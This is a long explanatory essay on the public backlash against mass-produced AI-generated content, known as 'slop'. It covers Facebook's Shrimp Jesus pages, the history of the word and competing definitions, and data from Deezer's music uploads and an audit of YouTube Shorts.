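# The Public Backlash Against AI-Generated Content

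## What "AI slop" means and how the backlash grew

AI slop is a disparaging name for text, images, audio and video that people make cheaply and in quantity with generative AI, and that many other people don't want to see. Generative AI means programs, such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, that turn a short written instruction (a prompt) into a finished piece. Since about 2024, people have responded with irritation, ridicule and protest to such pieces in social media feeds, search results and advertisements, and "slop" has become the common insult for them. Some critics think the pieces are bad, others object that a machine made them, and others object to how many there are.

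### Shrimp Jesus and the pages behind it

In March 2024, a picture of Jesus underwater, with his arms and torso made of shrimp, spread from Facebook to the rest of the internet. Similar pictures included Watermelon Jesus, Fanta Jesus, Spaghetti Jesus and Crab Jesus. The Crab Jesus picture, which showed smaller crabs worshipping him, was captioned "Made it with my own hands!" and drew 209,000 reactions.

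According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*, the page behind Shrimp Jesus had earlier shared clickbait links to a content farm, a website that publishes low-cost articles to sell advertising. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 81,000 followers. Spam pages posted a picture and put a link to an ad-filled site in the first comment. Scam pages offered to sell objects that did not exist, tried to get personal details out of commenters, or operated from stolen accounts. One page had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers. At the end of December 2023 it took the name "Life Nature", began to post AI-generated pictures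 and gained some 300,000 followers within a week. The band's booking agent said that someone had hacked it. Other creators in the sample posted AI images in bulk without disclosing it, but showed no clear sign of manipulation. Because DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that already posted many AI images, their findings describe how such pages operate, but not what share of Facebook they make up.

Most of the pictures were much duller than Shrimp Jesus. Houses and log cabins appeared on 43 of the pages, children on 28 and Jesus on only 13. Many commenters seem to have thought the ordinary pictures were real, and some congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting. The people who mocked the images were mostly not the people who liked them. 404 Media, a technology news site owned by its journalists, had been reporting on the images since December 2023. Its article *Facebook’s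 Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam* said that the images' usual audience either could not tell they were AI-generated or did not care, and that other people were baffled whenever someone shared the images with them. That is a reporter's impression, but it fits the comments that DiResta and Goldstein read.

Facebook itself paid some of the people making AI slop. In August 2024, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* traced many of the images to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who had learned the trade from YouTube videos and Telegram guides. In one Hindi-language video, an instructor named Gyan Abhishek points to a picture of a skeletal old man covered in insects and says Facebook now pays $100 for 1,000 likes. He adds that visitors from the United States are worth more because advertisers pay more to reach them, which helps explain why people in Asia were making pictures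 for American viewers. The $100 figure is an instructor's promise, though, and may not reflect typical earnings. The reporter, Jason Koebler, ran a page using prompts from such tutorials, and it failed, according to a summary of the investigation by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024).

### Why such content became abundant

The pictures cost almost nothing to make. Abhishek's video demonstrates an image generator with a free plan that can turn one line of text into a picture of an old woman, a birthday cake and a realistic Jesus celebrating with her. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) write in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, the proceedings of a Columbia University workshop, that generative AI has brought the marginal cost of content, the cost of making one more piece, close to zero. An illustrator who spends a day on a picture needs it to earn a day's pay, while someone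 who makes a hundred in an afternoon needs only one to catch on and can then make a hundred more like it.

Cheap production can also meet demand that nobody served before. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an idea from economics. Many people would enjoy something very specific, such as a video of a relative dancing or a conversation with a Power Ranger, but the audience for each is too small to repay a human maker. Once the cost of production falls far enough, the size of the audience no longer matters.

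Recommender systems can bring viewers to a new page that has none. This software chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, usually by predicting measurable engagement such as views, likes, comments, shares and watching time. On Facebook, posts from sources that users had not chosen to follow rose from 8% of main feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, according to company reports that DiResta and Goldstein compiled. Those figures cover all such posts, of which AI-generated content is only a part, but they show how a page could reach people who had never heard of it. In the third quarter of 2023, an unlabelled AI-generated picture of a kitchen whose stove knobs were slightly wrong became one of Facebook's most viewed posts, with 40 million views.

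DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's software promoted the images because they attracted engagement. They could not inspect the software, so they relied on the company's own figures and on their own feeds, which filled with AI-generated pictures after they had clicked on a few for research. A comment warning others that a picture is fake also counts as engagement, so critics may have helped spread the images.

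Social media platforms encourage AI slop by paying for popular posts. Makers post dozens of images a day, sometimes every hour, and an account that posts steadily can get an invitation to Facebook's bonus programme, as Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* explained. X, formerly Twitter, also shared revenue with users whose posts went viral, with similar results, according to Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop*. On the open web, the incentive is advertising. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 sites that consisted of AI-written articles with little human oversight in its first search, in spring 2023. By late 2024 it listed more than a thousand, most of which seemed to exist for the advertising money, as Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* reported. One operator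 told NewsGuard that the site had replaced its human writers with AI to save on wages.

Platforms first responded with AI labels, visible notices from the creator or the platform that a piece was made or altered with AI. Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in early 2024 that it would label the AI images it could detect, but DiResta and Goldstein reported in a March 2024 preprint that few of the images they saw had labels yet. One picture with more than a million engagements had the notice "False information", which Facebook had added after a Congolese fact-checking site examined it. Similar pictures on other pages had no notice.

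### From pig feed to word of the year

The word "slop" is much older than AI. According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), it meant "soft mud" in the 1700s and food waste, as in pig slop, in the 1800s, which led to the broader meaning of rubbish. The food-waste sense is probably older, since Language Log's *Ask LLOG*, a June 2026 discussion on a linguists' blog, cites a 1747 essay written as a complaint on behalf of pigs about the "nauseous Slop" they get from distillers and brewers. A reader of the blog also found an 1897 American book review that uses the word for bad books.

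*What is "slop," exactly?* traces the internet slang to the anonymous message board 4chan, where "goyslop", an antisemitic joke coined in 2016, became a name for cheap processed food. Other internet users dropped the antisemitism and used "slop" for any low-effort entertainment, a usage that the YouTuber Pyrocynical and his fans helped spread. The linguists doubted that this origin was needed to explain the word, since comparing bad reading to pig feed is so easy that writers may have done it many times independently. Both accounts can be true, since the forums made an old metaphor fashionable.

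Message board users began calling AI output "slop" around 2022, and the press was slow to follow. *Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives an example from *Rolling Stone* on 27 January 2024, in which the journalist Robert Evans described "synthetic information" as a fancy term for AI-generated slop. On 6 May 2024 an X user called deepfates wrote that "slop" was becoming a term of art for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) took up the idea and defined the word. Willison uses AI heavily and wanted a word that condemned a kind of behaviour rather than the tools. In *Spam, junk … slop?* (2024), Willison hoped the word would work as "spam" had, by making clear to people that publishing unreviewed AI content is bad manners.

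In June *The New York Times* published an article on the word, which The Star reprinted as *First came spam. Now, with AI, we've got slop* (2024). It left open whether "slop" would last or fade like "cheugy", a slang word popular in 2021. The linguist Adam Aleksic, whom the newspaper consulted, had not seen the new sense before the reporter's email, and a search then turned up only a few thousand uses online. Six months later, in *the linguistic observer effect*, Aleksic gave the article most of the credit for the word's success, since *The Washington Post* and *Business Insider* were using it within two weeks. The timing fits, but the word was already spreading in May, when *The Guardian* wrote about it, so the *Times* may have sped up its rise rather than started it.

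"Slop" was shortlisted for Oxford's word of the year in 2024 but lost to "brain rot". It won several such contests for 2025. The Australian Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" on 25 November 2025, then *The Economist* and Merriam-Webster chose "slop", as did the American Dialect Society in January 2026. The society's announcement, *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, observed that the word no longer needed "AI" in front of it. People have also coined new words from "slop". Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) collects "workslop" for hollow office documents, "slopaganda" for AI-made political images and dozens more, and reports that some people now call any AI-generated content slop, good or bad.

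### A disputed definition

Merriam-Webster defines slop as digital content "of low quality" that people produce, "usually in quantity", with artificial intelligence. By this definition, AI content must be low quality to count as slop, but it doesn't have to be mass-produced, so a single bad image can qualify.

Willison defines slop as AI-generated content that nobody asked for and nobody reviewed before sending it out. A typical example is a travel guide on a Microsoft site that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. The definition depends on what the sender did, so a single fluent email can be slop, while a poor AI picture that someone requested is not. It is hard to apply because readers can rarely know whether anyone checked a piece, and Willison doesn't always keep to it. In April 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments in a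 Reddit debating forum to see whether they changed people's minds. Willison called this "grade A slop" in a collection of posts on the subject, while granting that humans had reviewed the comments. The word "unwanted" is also a problem. When Willison shared the news about Facebook's payments, another user asked how images with hundreds of thousands of likes could be unwanted. Willison explained that the word was there so that the insult wouldn't cover more ethical uses of AI.

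Kommers and colleagues doubt that slop has a formal boundary, but they list three features that typical cases share. Slop is superficially competent, so it looks skilled but has little substance. It involves asymmetric effort, taking far less work than the same thing would have taken without AI. It is also mass producible, and even a picture made for one person qualifies if the process could turn out millions. Shrimp Jesus has all three features, being photorealistic, nearly effortless to make and one of a long series. Much of what people make for their own amusement has them too, and Kommers and colleagues accept this because they do not regard slop as worthless. They point out that Norman Rockwell, whose paintings critics once sneered at as kitsch, now has a museum.

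Max Read, a journalist who writes a newsletter on internet culture, proposes that slop is anything its makers have so fully optimised for easy production and consumption that it has no character left. By this definition slop doesn't have to be made by AI, and Read's examples include formulaic film scripts and interchangeable cars. Read admits a problem with the definition, since hammers all look alike too and aren't slop. If the proposal is right, though, AI speeds up the production of slop but isn't what people dislike about it.

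In the Columbia proceedings of June 2026, Weedon and colleagues find no consensus definition of "slop" and fear that the word lumps together spam, distaste for a visual style, automation at scale, mass-produced political messaging and experimental art. They compare it to "fake news", which began as a label for invented stories and became a partisan weapon. They warn that a platform that tries to reduce "slop" without deciding which of these it means may suppress odd but harmless art while leaving scams alone, or be accused of enforcing taste. For this reason, some workshop participants wanted to use the word neutrally. Others thought the insult was useful because it points to something platforms ought to deal with, and the disagreement was not resolved.

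### How the backlash grew

In 2023 complaints about AI-generated content came mostly from specialists, such as NewsGuard's analysts and a few technology reporters. The wider public began mocking the AI-generated "Shrimp Jesus" images in March 2024, and by June people were calling such content "slop". The discovery in August 2024 that Facebook was paying for the images shifted some of the blame from anonymous spammers to the platforms.

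In 2025, people began to refuse AI-generated content that disrupted their work. On 6 May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that the project would immediately ban anyone who sent it a security report it judged to be AI slop. Later that month, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist, and its owner admitted that nobody there had reviewed the section. On 24 November, around the time of the dictionaries' announcements, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write new articles from scratch.

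By the end of July 2026, LinkedIn had added the insult to its own controls with a button marked "Seems Like AI Slop", according to a report listed on 404 Media's *AI Slop* page. In October 2026, Li and Banks published a definition of slop based on 516 Reddit posts and comments about it. *Defective, amplified, contested* (Giglietto, 2026) summarizes their definition as AI-generated content with built-in defects that platforms help spread and audiences contest.

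There are three main explanations for the backlash. The quality explanation is that people object because the individual pieces are bad. The origin explanation is that they object because a machine made the piece, however good it is. The volume explanation is that the amount of such content worsens the whole environment, even if no single piece does much harm. Shrimp Jesus fits all three, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. An attractive, flawless picture of a log cabin with an AI label would be a better test. If quality matters, people shouldn't mind the picture. If origin matters, they should like it less once they read the label. If volume matters, they should accept one such picture but object when their feed is full of them.

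## Is the problem the volume or the quality?

Pereira (2026), in *From slop to slop*, writes that AI slop "is about the volume of content, not about the quality." Gabriel Pereira, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has also built a small slop factory that runs on one computer. According to the University of Amsterdam's *PEPTalk #29* (2026), it starts from an image in an AI training dataset. One small model describes the image, another writes a story from the description, and others turn the story into a 40-second video with narration and music. Pereira calls the result sloppy and uncanny. The factory shows how the method leads to volume, because once the chain works, making another clip takes only computer time, whether or not anyone wants it. But because the clips are poor, they can't show that quality is irrelevant.

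Weedon and colleagues compare slop to plastic. A single piece seems trivial, but plastic is cheap to make and hard to remove, so the damage comes from accumulation. They also compare slop to spam, which costs almost nothing to send but leaves platforms and users to filter it. At their workshop, Renée DiResta gave the example of fake reviews: one may not matter, but 10,000 are a different problem. Shoppers can't ignore fake reviews once they make up most of a product's rating.

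They also worry about crowding out, where slop displaces other work in a platform's ranking. The maker of The French Whisperer, a YouTube history channel, reported that views had fallen by roughly 60% in a year and blamed the surge of AI-made history videos. That is one creator's account, and views fall for many reasons. Weedon and colleagues accept that the evidence of wider damage is uneven, partly because the platforms keep the data needed to measure it to themselves.

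Willison (2026) quoted a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who defined slop as content that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. Neurotica had in mind a coworker who forwards raw output from Gemini, Google's chatbot. If the coworker spends one minute on the prompt and twenty recipients each spend ten minutes reading the memo, one minute of work has used up 200 minutes of reading. Furze wrote in *The Effort Economy of Slop* that the definition captured the burden on whoever has to make sense of the finished product.

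Taken literally, the definition is too broad, since a holiday snapshot also takes less time to shoot than to look at. It also doesn't mention quantity, so a single memo can qualify. Its connection to volume is indirect. When writing took longer than reading, a writer's time limited how much others had to read, and generative AI removes that limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed holds 100 items and a reader wants 10 of them. The reader has to look at an item for 3 seconds to know whether it is one of the 10. On average, the reader checks 10 items to find each wanted one, which takes 30 seconds.

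If the feed gains 300 more unwanted items, no worse than the 90 already there, it holds 400 items and still only 10 wanted ones. The reader now has to check 40 items to find each wanted one, which takes 120 seconds. Although no item has become worse, a reader with five minutes now finds two or three wanted items instead of all 10.

But platforms don't show everything people upload. If the recommender system removes 90% of the additions, 30 remain and the feed holds 130 items. The reader then checks 13 items for each wanted one, which takes 39 seconds, only 9 more than at the start.

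The time needed to find one wanted item is t × (N + sA) / W, where t is the time per look, N the number of original items, A the number of additions, s the share of the additions that reach the reader, and W the number of wanted items. If the additions grew tenfold to 3,000 and the ranking let through only 1% of them, the reader would still see 30 and still spend 39 seconds. A count of uploads therefore can't establish harm to an audience. Weedon and colleagues cite an estimate of over 100,000 new songs uploaded per day, but a listener may hear none of the AI-made ones or a great many. Measuring s requires an audit of what people actually see. For an editor or volunteer who has to read everything that arrives, s is 1.

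Filtering can also hide items the reader wants. If the ranking that removes 270 of the additions hides 2 of the 10 wanted items, the reader sees 128 items, 8 of them wanted. Finding each wanted item then takes an average of 16 checks, or 48 seconds, and the people who made the two hidden items lose a reader who would have wanted their work.

The example depends on the additions being unwanted. If the reader wanted 30 of the 300 new items, 40 of the 400 would be wanted and the time spent per wanted item would stay at 30 seconds. Volume does harm only when the reader wants a smaller share of the new material than of the old. This condition partly brings quality back into the explanation, but an item can be good and still unwanted. A reader who has already seen nine similar articles about sleep does not want a tenth, even a competent one. The new items in the example are also exactly as good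 as the 90 the reader was already skipping without protest.

The example also uses 3 seconds for every look, but AI-generated content often seems competent at first, so it may take longer to dismiss. If each addition took 6 seconds, the time per wanted item would be 210 seconds instead of 120. If an AI label let the reader skip each addition after 1 second, it would fall to 60. A person could therefore welcome labels and skip labelled content just to save time. Avoiding labelled content fits the origin explanation, but it doesn't prove that the person minds that a machine made it.

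*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) builds a similar cost into an economic model. The cost of searching a platform rises with β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the amount of AI content and β and η set the strength of the effect. Unlike in the example above, each further piece adds less to the cost than the one before. People who publish AI content gain from their own pieces and ignore the slight increase in everybody else's search costs, much as drivers ignore the delay their own cars cause others. In the model, total welfare can fall even when all copyright disputes are settled. The paper proposes regulating producers by whether their volume causes congestion. The cost function is an assumption, so we can't use the model to estimate how large the cost is in real feeds.

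### When abundance spoils good work

In March 2025, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel described a problem that better filtering would do little to solve, because people wanted the images that caused it. OpenAI had just released an image generator that could redraw any photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, Hayao Miyazaki's animation studio. A post recommending it for family photos had 20 million views, and Ghibli-style pictures were soon everywhere online. In *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel writes that he was delighted by a picture of his own children but rather sad by the third picture.

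Hoel compared a scene that took a Ghibli artist 15 months with an AI version that took 30 seconds to prompt, and found that the AI version lacked the original's complexity and personality. But Hoel thinks enough near copies can still make the originals feel less meaningful.

Hoel believes that mass imitation drains a style of meaning, much as repeating a word many times turns it into a meaningless noise. The effect on words, called semantic satiation, may occur because neurons respond less strongly to repeated stimulation, or because attention moves from the word's meaning to its sound. Hoel expected to feel more distant from *My Neighbor Totoro*, the Ghibli film his children choose every weekend. In the same week, Colin Fraser, in a comment that Willison collected, described slop as ten million nearly identical cartoon selfies that nobody will remember in detail.

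Hoel's evidence is one viewer's feelings and some similar reports from other people online. Semantic satiation sets in quickly and soon wears off, and Hoel doesn't test whether anything like it happens to a style over months or years. Still, the idea differs from the volume explanation in the worked example, where unwanted items waste a reader's time, because Hoel argues that even images people asked for and enjoyed reduce the value of others. The journalist Ryan Broderick had made a related point in a definition quoted by Willison (2024), saying that a piece can feel worthless because there is so much of its kind. Broderick applied this to human work as well, counting Taylor Swift's many alternate versions of songs as slop.

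*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) formalizes part of this idea by modeling creators who choose whether to use AI. The private advantage of using it is the expected payoff with AI minus the expected payoff without it. There is also a redundancy cost, because people who use the same model produce similar things. This cost is low when few others use the model, grows as more join and eventually levels off. A creator should use AI as long as the advantage exceeds the cost, so people can sensibly adopt a model whose output is less varied than human work. In the model the cost falls on creators who use AI, while in Hoel's essay it also falls on Miyazaki, who did not use it.

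Scott Alexander answered Hoel in Astral Codex Ten's *The Colors of Her Coat* by placing AI in a long history of wonders becoming ordinary. Ultramarine, the purest blue available to medieval European painters, came from a stone mined in Afghanistan and was so expensive that they largely kept it for the Virgin Mary's coat. In the nineteenth century a chemist learned to make it synthetically, and now people walk past it without noticing. Opera lovers once had to travel to Italy to hear the tenor Enrico Caruso, until recordings let them hear him elsewhere. Alexander adds that photographs made accurate views of Paris easy to get and modern travel made Jerusalem easy to visit.

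Alexander admits that the loss of wonder at a live Caruso performance is real, but he can't wish the phonograph away. He considers whether greater variety makes up for the loss, or whether cheap art will lead to new forms, and finds neither idea fully convincing. His advice is for individuals, who can still choose to attend closely to old things. He says a person who can't enjoy *Totoro* after seeing too many imitations has a "skill issue". He doesn't apply the phrase to society, since some people will lack the skill, and he supports Hoel's search for a collective solution.

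Alexander and Hoel disagree less than this exchange suggests. Alexander's examples are precedents for the effect Hoel fears, and the two writers disagree about whether AI is a special case and how much one person can do. Neither writer shows that people in general value Ghibli's films less than they did before March 2025. One reader of Hoel's essay expected a better outcome, comparing AI art to fast food, which spread across Europe until people who had grown up with it went back to their grandmothers' recipes.

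### Floods before AI

Critics of the term "AI slop" often point out that people have flooded the internet with content without AI. Around 2009, the American company Demand Media published 4,000 articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Gresham's Law of the Web*. Software identified what people were searching for and what advertisers would pay for, and freelancers wrote the articles for $7 to $15 each.

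In February 2011, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a change that lowered the ranking of low-quality sites and noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Google named no targets, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011) connected the change with content farms such as Demand Media's eHow. The change left the articles on the web but made people less likely to see them.

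Obiter's *Slop was never about the AI*, an editor's opinion column, concludes that "AI" is the wrong word to be angry about, because people produced slop by hand too and nobody decided that humans were the problem. The columnist suggests that people blame the machine because it is the only producer of rubbish whose feelings they can't hurt. The column also suggests that a long text used to prove that someone had spent time on it, and with AI it no longer does. These points count against the origin explanation but not the volume explanation, since people also objected to the flood of text from content farms, which humans wrote.

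The column also addresses a harder argument from Chris Best, a co-founder of the newsletter platform Substack. Best compares large amounts of generated language to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through. He argues that even if the text is good, readers have to keep asking whether it is real and whether anybody would answer them. The columnist replies that the offence is publishing more than you have read yourself, which people can do without AI, and that the remedy in 2011 was to make the practice unprofitable.

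The columnist concedes that the economics have changed, but the change matters more than that concession suggests. At $7 to $15 each, 4,000 articles would have cost $28,000 to $60,000 a day. Even very low pay set a minimum cost for flooding the web, and each article had to earn back its fee. AI removes most of that cost. The 2011 episode is therefore good evidence that cutting exposure can work, but weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

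In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, Deni Ellis Béchard argues from the history of older media that quick, cheap production lets more people take part, and that some of them make things worth keeping. The article begins with the complaint in Ecclesiastes that there is no end to the making of books, followed by the cheap chapbooks and ballads that came after the printing press. In the early 1700s, poor writers in London's Grub Street turned out pamphlets, satires and sensational stories for whoever would pay, and Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary listed "grubstreet" as a word for poor-quality work. Yet Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for that market too. By 1908, about 8,000 American nickelodeons, storefront cinemas that charged five cents, were showing films nonstop, many of them rubbish. Later, the makers of cheap B-movies trained Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese.

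Westbrook (2026), in *AI Slop’s Carnival of (Im)possibilities*, places the claim that slop is killing the internet in a longer tradition of fear that the cultural theorist Mikhail Epstein calls "horrology". *notes on slop* (2026) attributes much of the rubbish that predates AI to the need to fill space, since newspapers print filler to have something new and television channels run bad daytime talk shows to stay on air.

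These histories are biased by hindsight. We remember Defoe and Swift because their work survived, but nobody counted the good writers whom readers never found. The older floods were also limited, because producers needed people to choose to pay a penny for a ballad or a nickel for a film, and newspapers had only so many pages to fill. A feed is endless, and its users have to look at an item before they can decide whether they want it. Béchard also treats the present wave as different, because the content costs almost nothing to make, but everybody else has to give it attention and make the effort to doubt what they see.

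### Does slop meet a real demand?

Three days after Pereira's essay, Kommers and colleagues published an article in *ACM AI Letters* asking why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value. They argue that it serves the many small audiences that human makers can't afford to supply. Economists call the balance between the benefit of such niche products and the cost of making them "optimum product diversity," and AI shifts that balance by making nearly everything cheap to produce. The article's main example is a child who would love to see a video of their father dancing wildly in his underwear, which he won't do but an AI tool can generate.

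The same reasoning applies to less appealing uses. Employees can produce endless reports they don't believe matter, dictators can produce propaganda, and scientists can publish a series of tiny advances. In each case the material doesn't have to be good, because producing it takes so little effort.

Kommers and colleagues also compare AI slop to kitsch, the commercial culture for the urban masses that the critic Clement Greenberg attacked in 1939 as mechanical, formulaic and parasitic on real art. They think his description fits slop rather well. But his targets included the popular songs of Tin Pan Alley, which people now call the Great American Songbook. They note that anyone who says AI slop is uniquely worse than earlier low-quality culture is repeating what Greenberg said. They add that people can use inferior material to express things that matter to them, so even bad slop deserves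 study.

In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) agree with Kommers and colleagues that slop deserves study but reject most of their argument. Kommers and colleagues define slop as mass producible and lacking in communicative intent. The first counterexample is a child who wants one particular video, of their father dancing, and means something by it. Kommers and colleagues have a partial defence on mass production, since their definition allows for pieces made for personal use. But they also say that slop is designed to reach a mass audience, and a joke for one family isn't. The example shows that people can have a use for generative AI, but not that they have a use for what fills their feeds.

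Nishal and colleagues next point out that platforms design their interfaces to keep people scrolling, so the platforms may have created some of the appetite for endless content. They see no clear reason to give that appetite the same weight as a wish people would have had anyway. Their doubt is fair, but they offer no way to tell the two kinds of demand apart, and call for interviews and surveys to find out why people watch slop. The puzzle that Kommers and colleagues begin with also has a simpler answer, which is that a piece that costs almost nothing to make can be profitable even if nearly everybody dislikes it. Few people take the spread of spam, for example, as a sign of unmet demand for it.

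Nishal and colleagues reply that critics' past mistakes about some low culture would equally justify a revival of spam and clickbait. They argue that kitsch recovered its reputation because it aspired to recognisable standards and because many people shared the same objects and discussed them for years. Fan fiction has earned scholarly respect in a similar way, through communities with their own conventions. A video made for one child has no such community. This objection applies to personalised videos but not to all slop. Weedon and colleagues describe Italian Brainrot, a TikTok craze in early 2025 for AI-made characters with mock-Italian names, such as a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head. People remixed the characters and made up new ones, and part of the joke was on AI slop itself.

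The reply comes closest to the volume explanation when it discusses costs. Kommers and colleagues count the cost to the person who writes the prompt, which is close to zero. Nishal and colleagues add energy use, the growing power of large technology companies, and the lack of consent from people such as the father. They also warn that a flood of political material might shift collective behaviour even if no single piece manipulates anyone. They believe the quantity of slop is large enough to make it different in kind, not just in degree.

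In the worked example, both sides could be right about different things. While the father's video stays on the family's phone, it gives the child one more thing they want and changes nobody else's feed. If the family and millions of others post their videos, the father's video becomes one of the 300 additions to a stranger's feed. Unmet demand can explain why people make such things, but it doesn't resolve the complaints of strangers who have to scroll past them.

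### What each explanation predicts

Most of this debate took place while AI output was improving quickly, and the three explanations differ most on how that improvement should affect the backlash.

| What changes | Quality explanation | Origin explanation | Volume explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output gets better, and people see as much of it as before | The backlash fades | It continues wherever people know or suspect that a machine made the piece | It continues, unless people want as large a share of the new material as of the rest |
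| People see much less AI content of the same standard | Complaints fall in step, and each bad piece annoys as much as before | Complaints fall in step, and each AI piece annoys as much as before | Each remaining piece annoys less as well |
| Cheap human labour produces an equal flood of equally dull work | People object just as much | People object much less | People object just as much |

If the quality explanation is right, the backlash should fade first where AI improves first and where bad work costs its producer money. In a 2026 essay that Willison quotes, Soohoon Choi expects this to happen in programming, because good code is cheaper to generate and maintain, and competition between AI models rewards it. The argument is harder to apply to a Facebook page, whose owner gets paid for reactions and loses nothing if the picture is silly.

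Standards can also rise along with quality. In another post Willison collected, Thane Ruthenis recalls enjoying the dense, intelligent-seeming summaries from Deep Research, an AI research tool, at first. The summaries lost their appeal once Ruthenis learned to recognise the pattern and decided that most of it was slop. If many people learn this way, complaints about quality could continue for years even as the output improves by any fixed measure.

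If the origin explanation is right, better output will move the argument from flaws to disclosure. Once people can't see or hear a difference, their reaction depends on what they are told or suspect. They should want labels more, feel cheated when they learn late that something was AI-generated, and sometimes wrongly accuse human makers of using AI.

If the problem is volume, better AI content could make it worse. More convincing pieces take longer to dismiss, and, if Hoel is right, closer imitations drain more from the originals. Improvement would help if people wanted the new pieces at least as often as the rest of the feed, which means at least 30 of the 300 in the worked example. It would also help if better AI produced better filters, so that fewer unwanted pieces reached anyone.

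A rise or fall in complaints wouldn't show which explanation is right. If complaints grow along with AI content, the cause could be volume, quality or origin, because more pieces mean more bad pieces and more machine-made ones. If complaints fade, AI may have improved, or people may have got used to its work, as Alexander's history of ultramarine would suggest. A sharper version of the log cabin test would show the same picture to two groups, one that sees few such pictures in its feed and one that sees many. If the second group judges it more harshly, neither the picture's quality nor its origin can explain the difference.

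## How much AI-generated content people are shown

That test needs two groups whose feeds contain different amounts of AI-generated content, but platforms rarely publish how much anyone's feed contains. Outside counts of AI's share range from about 1% to almost 60%, partly because they measure different quantities.

AI's share of content can mean its share of uploads, exposure or consumption. Uploads are the new material added to a platform, exposure is what the platform shows people, and consumption is what they go on to watch, read or hear. Suppose 50 of every 100 new videos on a platform are AI-generated. The recommender system gives them 10 of every 100 places in people's feeds, and viewers swipe past them so fast that they fill only 4 of every 100 minutes watched. A news story could correctly report AI's share of this platform as 50%, 10% or 4%. The volume explanation depends mostly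 on exposure, as the example of the 100-item feed showed.

### Music uploads and music listening

The gap between how much AI-generated content is uploaded and how much people play is clearest in music. Since January 2025 the French streaming service Deezer has checked incoming tracks with an AI detector, software that estimates whether a machine made a piece. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, but these accounted for only 1–3% of streams, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

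Deezer counted 10,000 AI tracks uploaded a day in January 2025, 60,000 a year later and 75,000 in April 2026, as Music Business Worldwide reported. They made up 39% of deliveries in January 2026 and, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), about 44% in April. These shares imply totals of roughly 154,000 and 170,000 tracks a day, which leaves about 94,000 other tracks a day in January and 95,000 in April. Over those months, at least, AI music seems to have added to human music rather than replaced it.

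Even the 1–3% figure overstates how much AI music people hear. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, people listening to AI tracks account for 0.3% of all streams.

Deezer excludes the AI tracks it detects from its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners mostly find them by searching or by importing them from another service. The 1–3% figure therefore comes from a platform that filters AI music, and listeners elsewhere may hear more. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed 75 million spam tracks in a year, but that doesn't show how much AI music its listeners hear, because people can make spam without AI and the number of tracks removed doesn't measure listening.

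Deezer also checked the playlists that new users brought from other services. Of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI music without knowing it, because 57% and 74% add up to 31 points more than 100%. They may not be alike, since Deezer advertises its policy on AI music and may attract people who care about the subject. The 57% also counts a person with one AI song among a thousand the same as a person with nine hundred, so it is compatible with AI's tiny share of streams.

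Deezer says its users clearly want a way to remove AI music, and it plans to add a switch that hides it from search results. Users rarely hear AI music on Deezer, so those who want it removed are probably not reacting to how much of it they hear there. They more likely object to it because AI made it, although some may have heard a lot of it before they joined.

### Counting videos in feeds and search results

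No video platform publishes figures like Deezer's, so auditors open an account and count the AI-generated videos it is shown. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 for its *AI Slop Report* and reviewed the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It found nothing objectionable in the first 16. Of the 500, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were "brainrot", which Kapwing defines as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is often, but not always, made with AI. A PPC Land headline then wrongly described the 33% as AI-generated slop.

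Kapwing opened only one account, and a feed responds to what its user lingers on, so another new account might have produced quite a different figure. Even if the 500 videos had been independent random draws, chance alone could have moved the 21% by about 3.6 percentage points either way. Kapwing says that only Google, YouTube's owner, can tell whether the algorithm favoured these videos or people were uploading so many of them.

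The same report lists channels' views, which measure consumption. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel that posts realistic videos of a monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views, the most of any AI slop channel Kapwing found. Calculating its share of all YouTube views would require the total for all videos over the same period, which only YouTube has.

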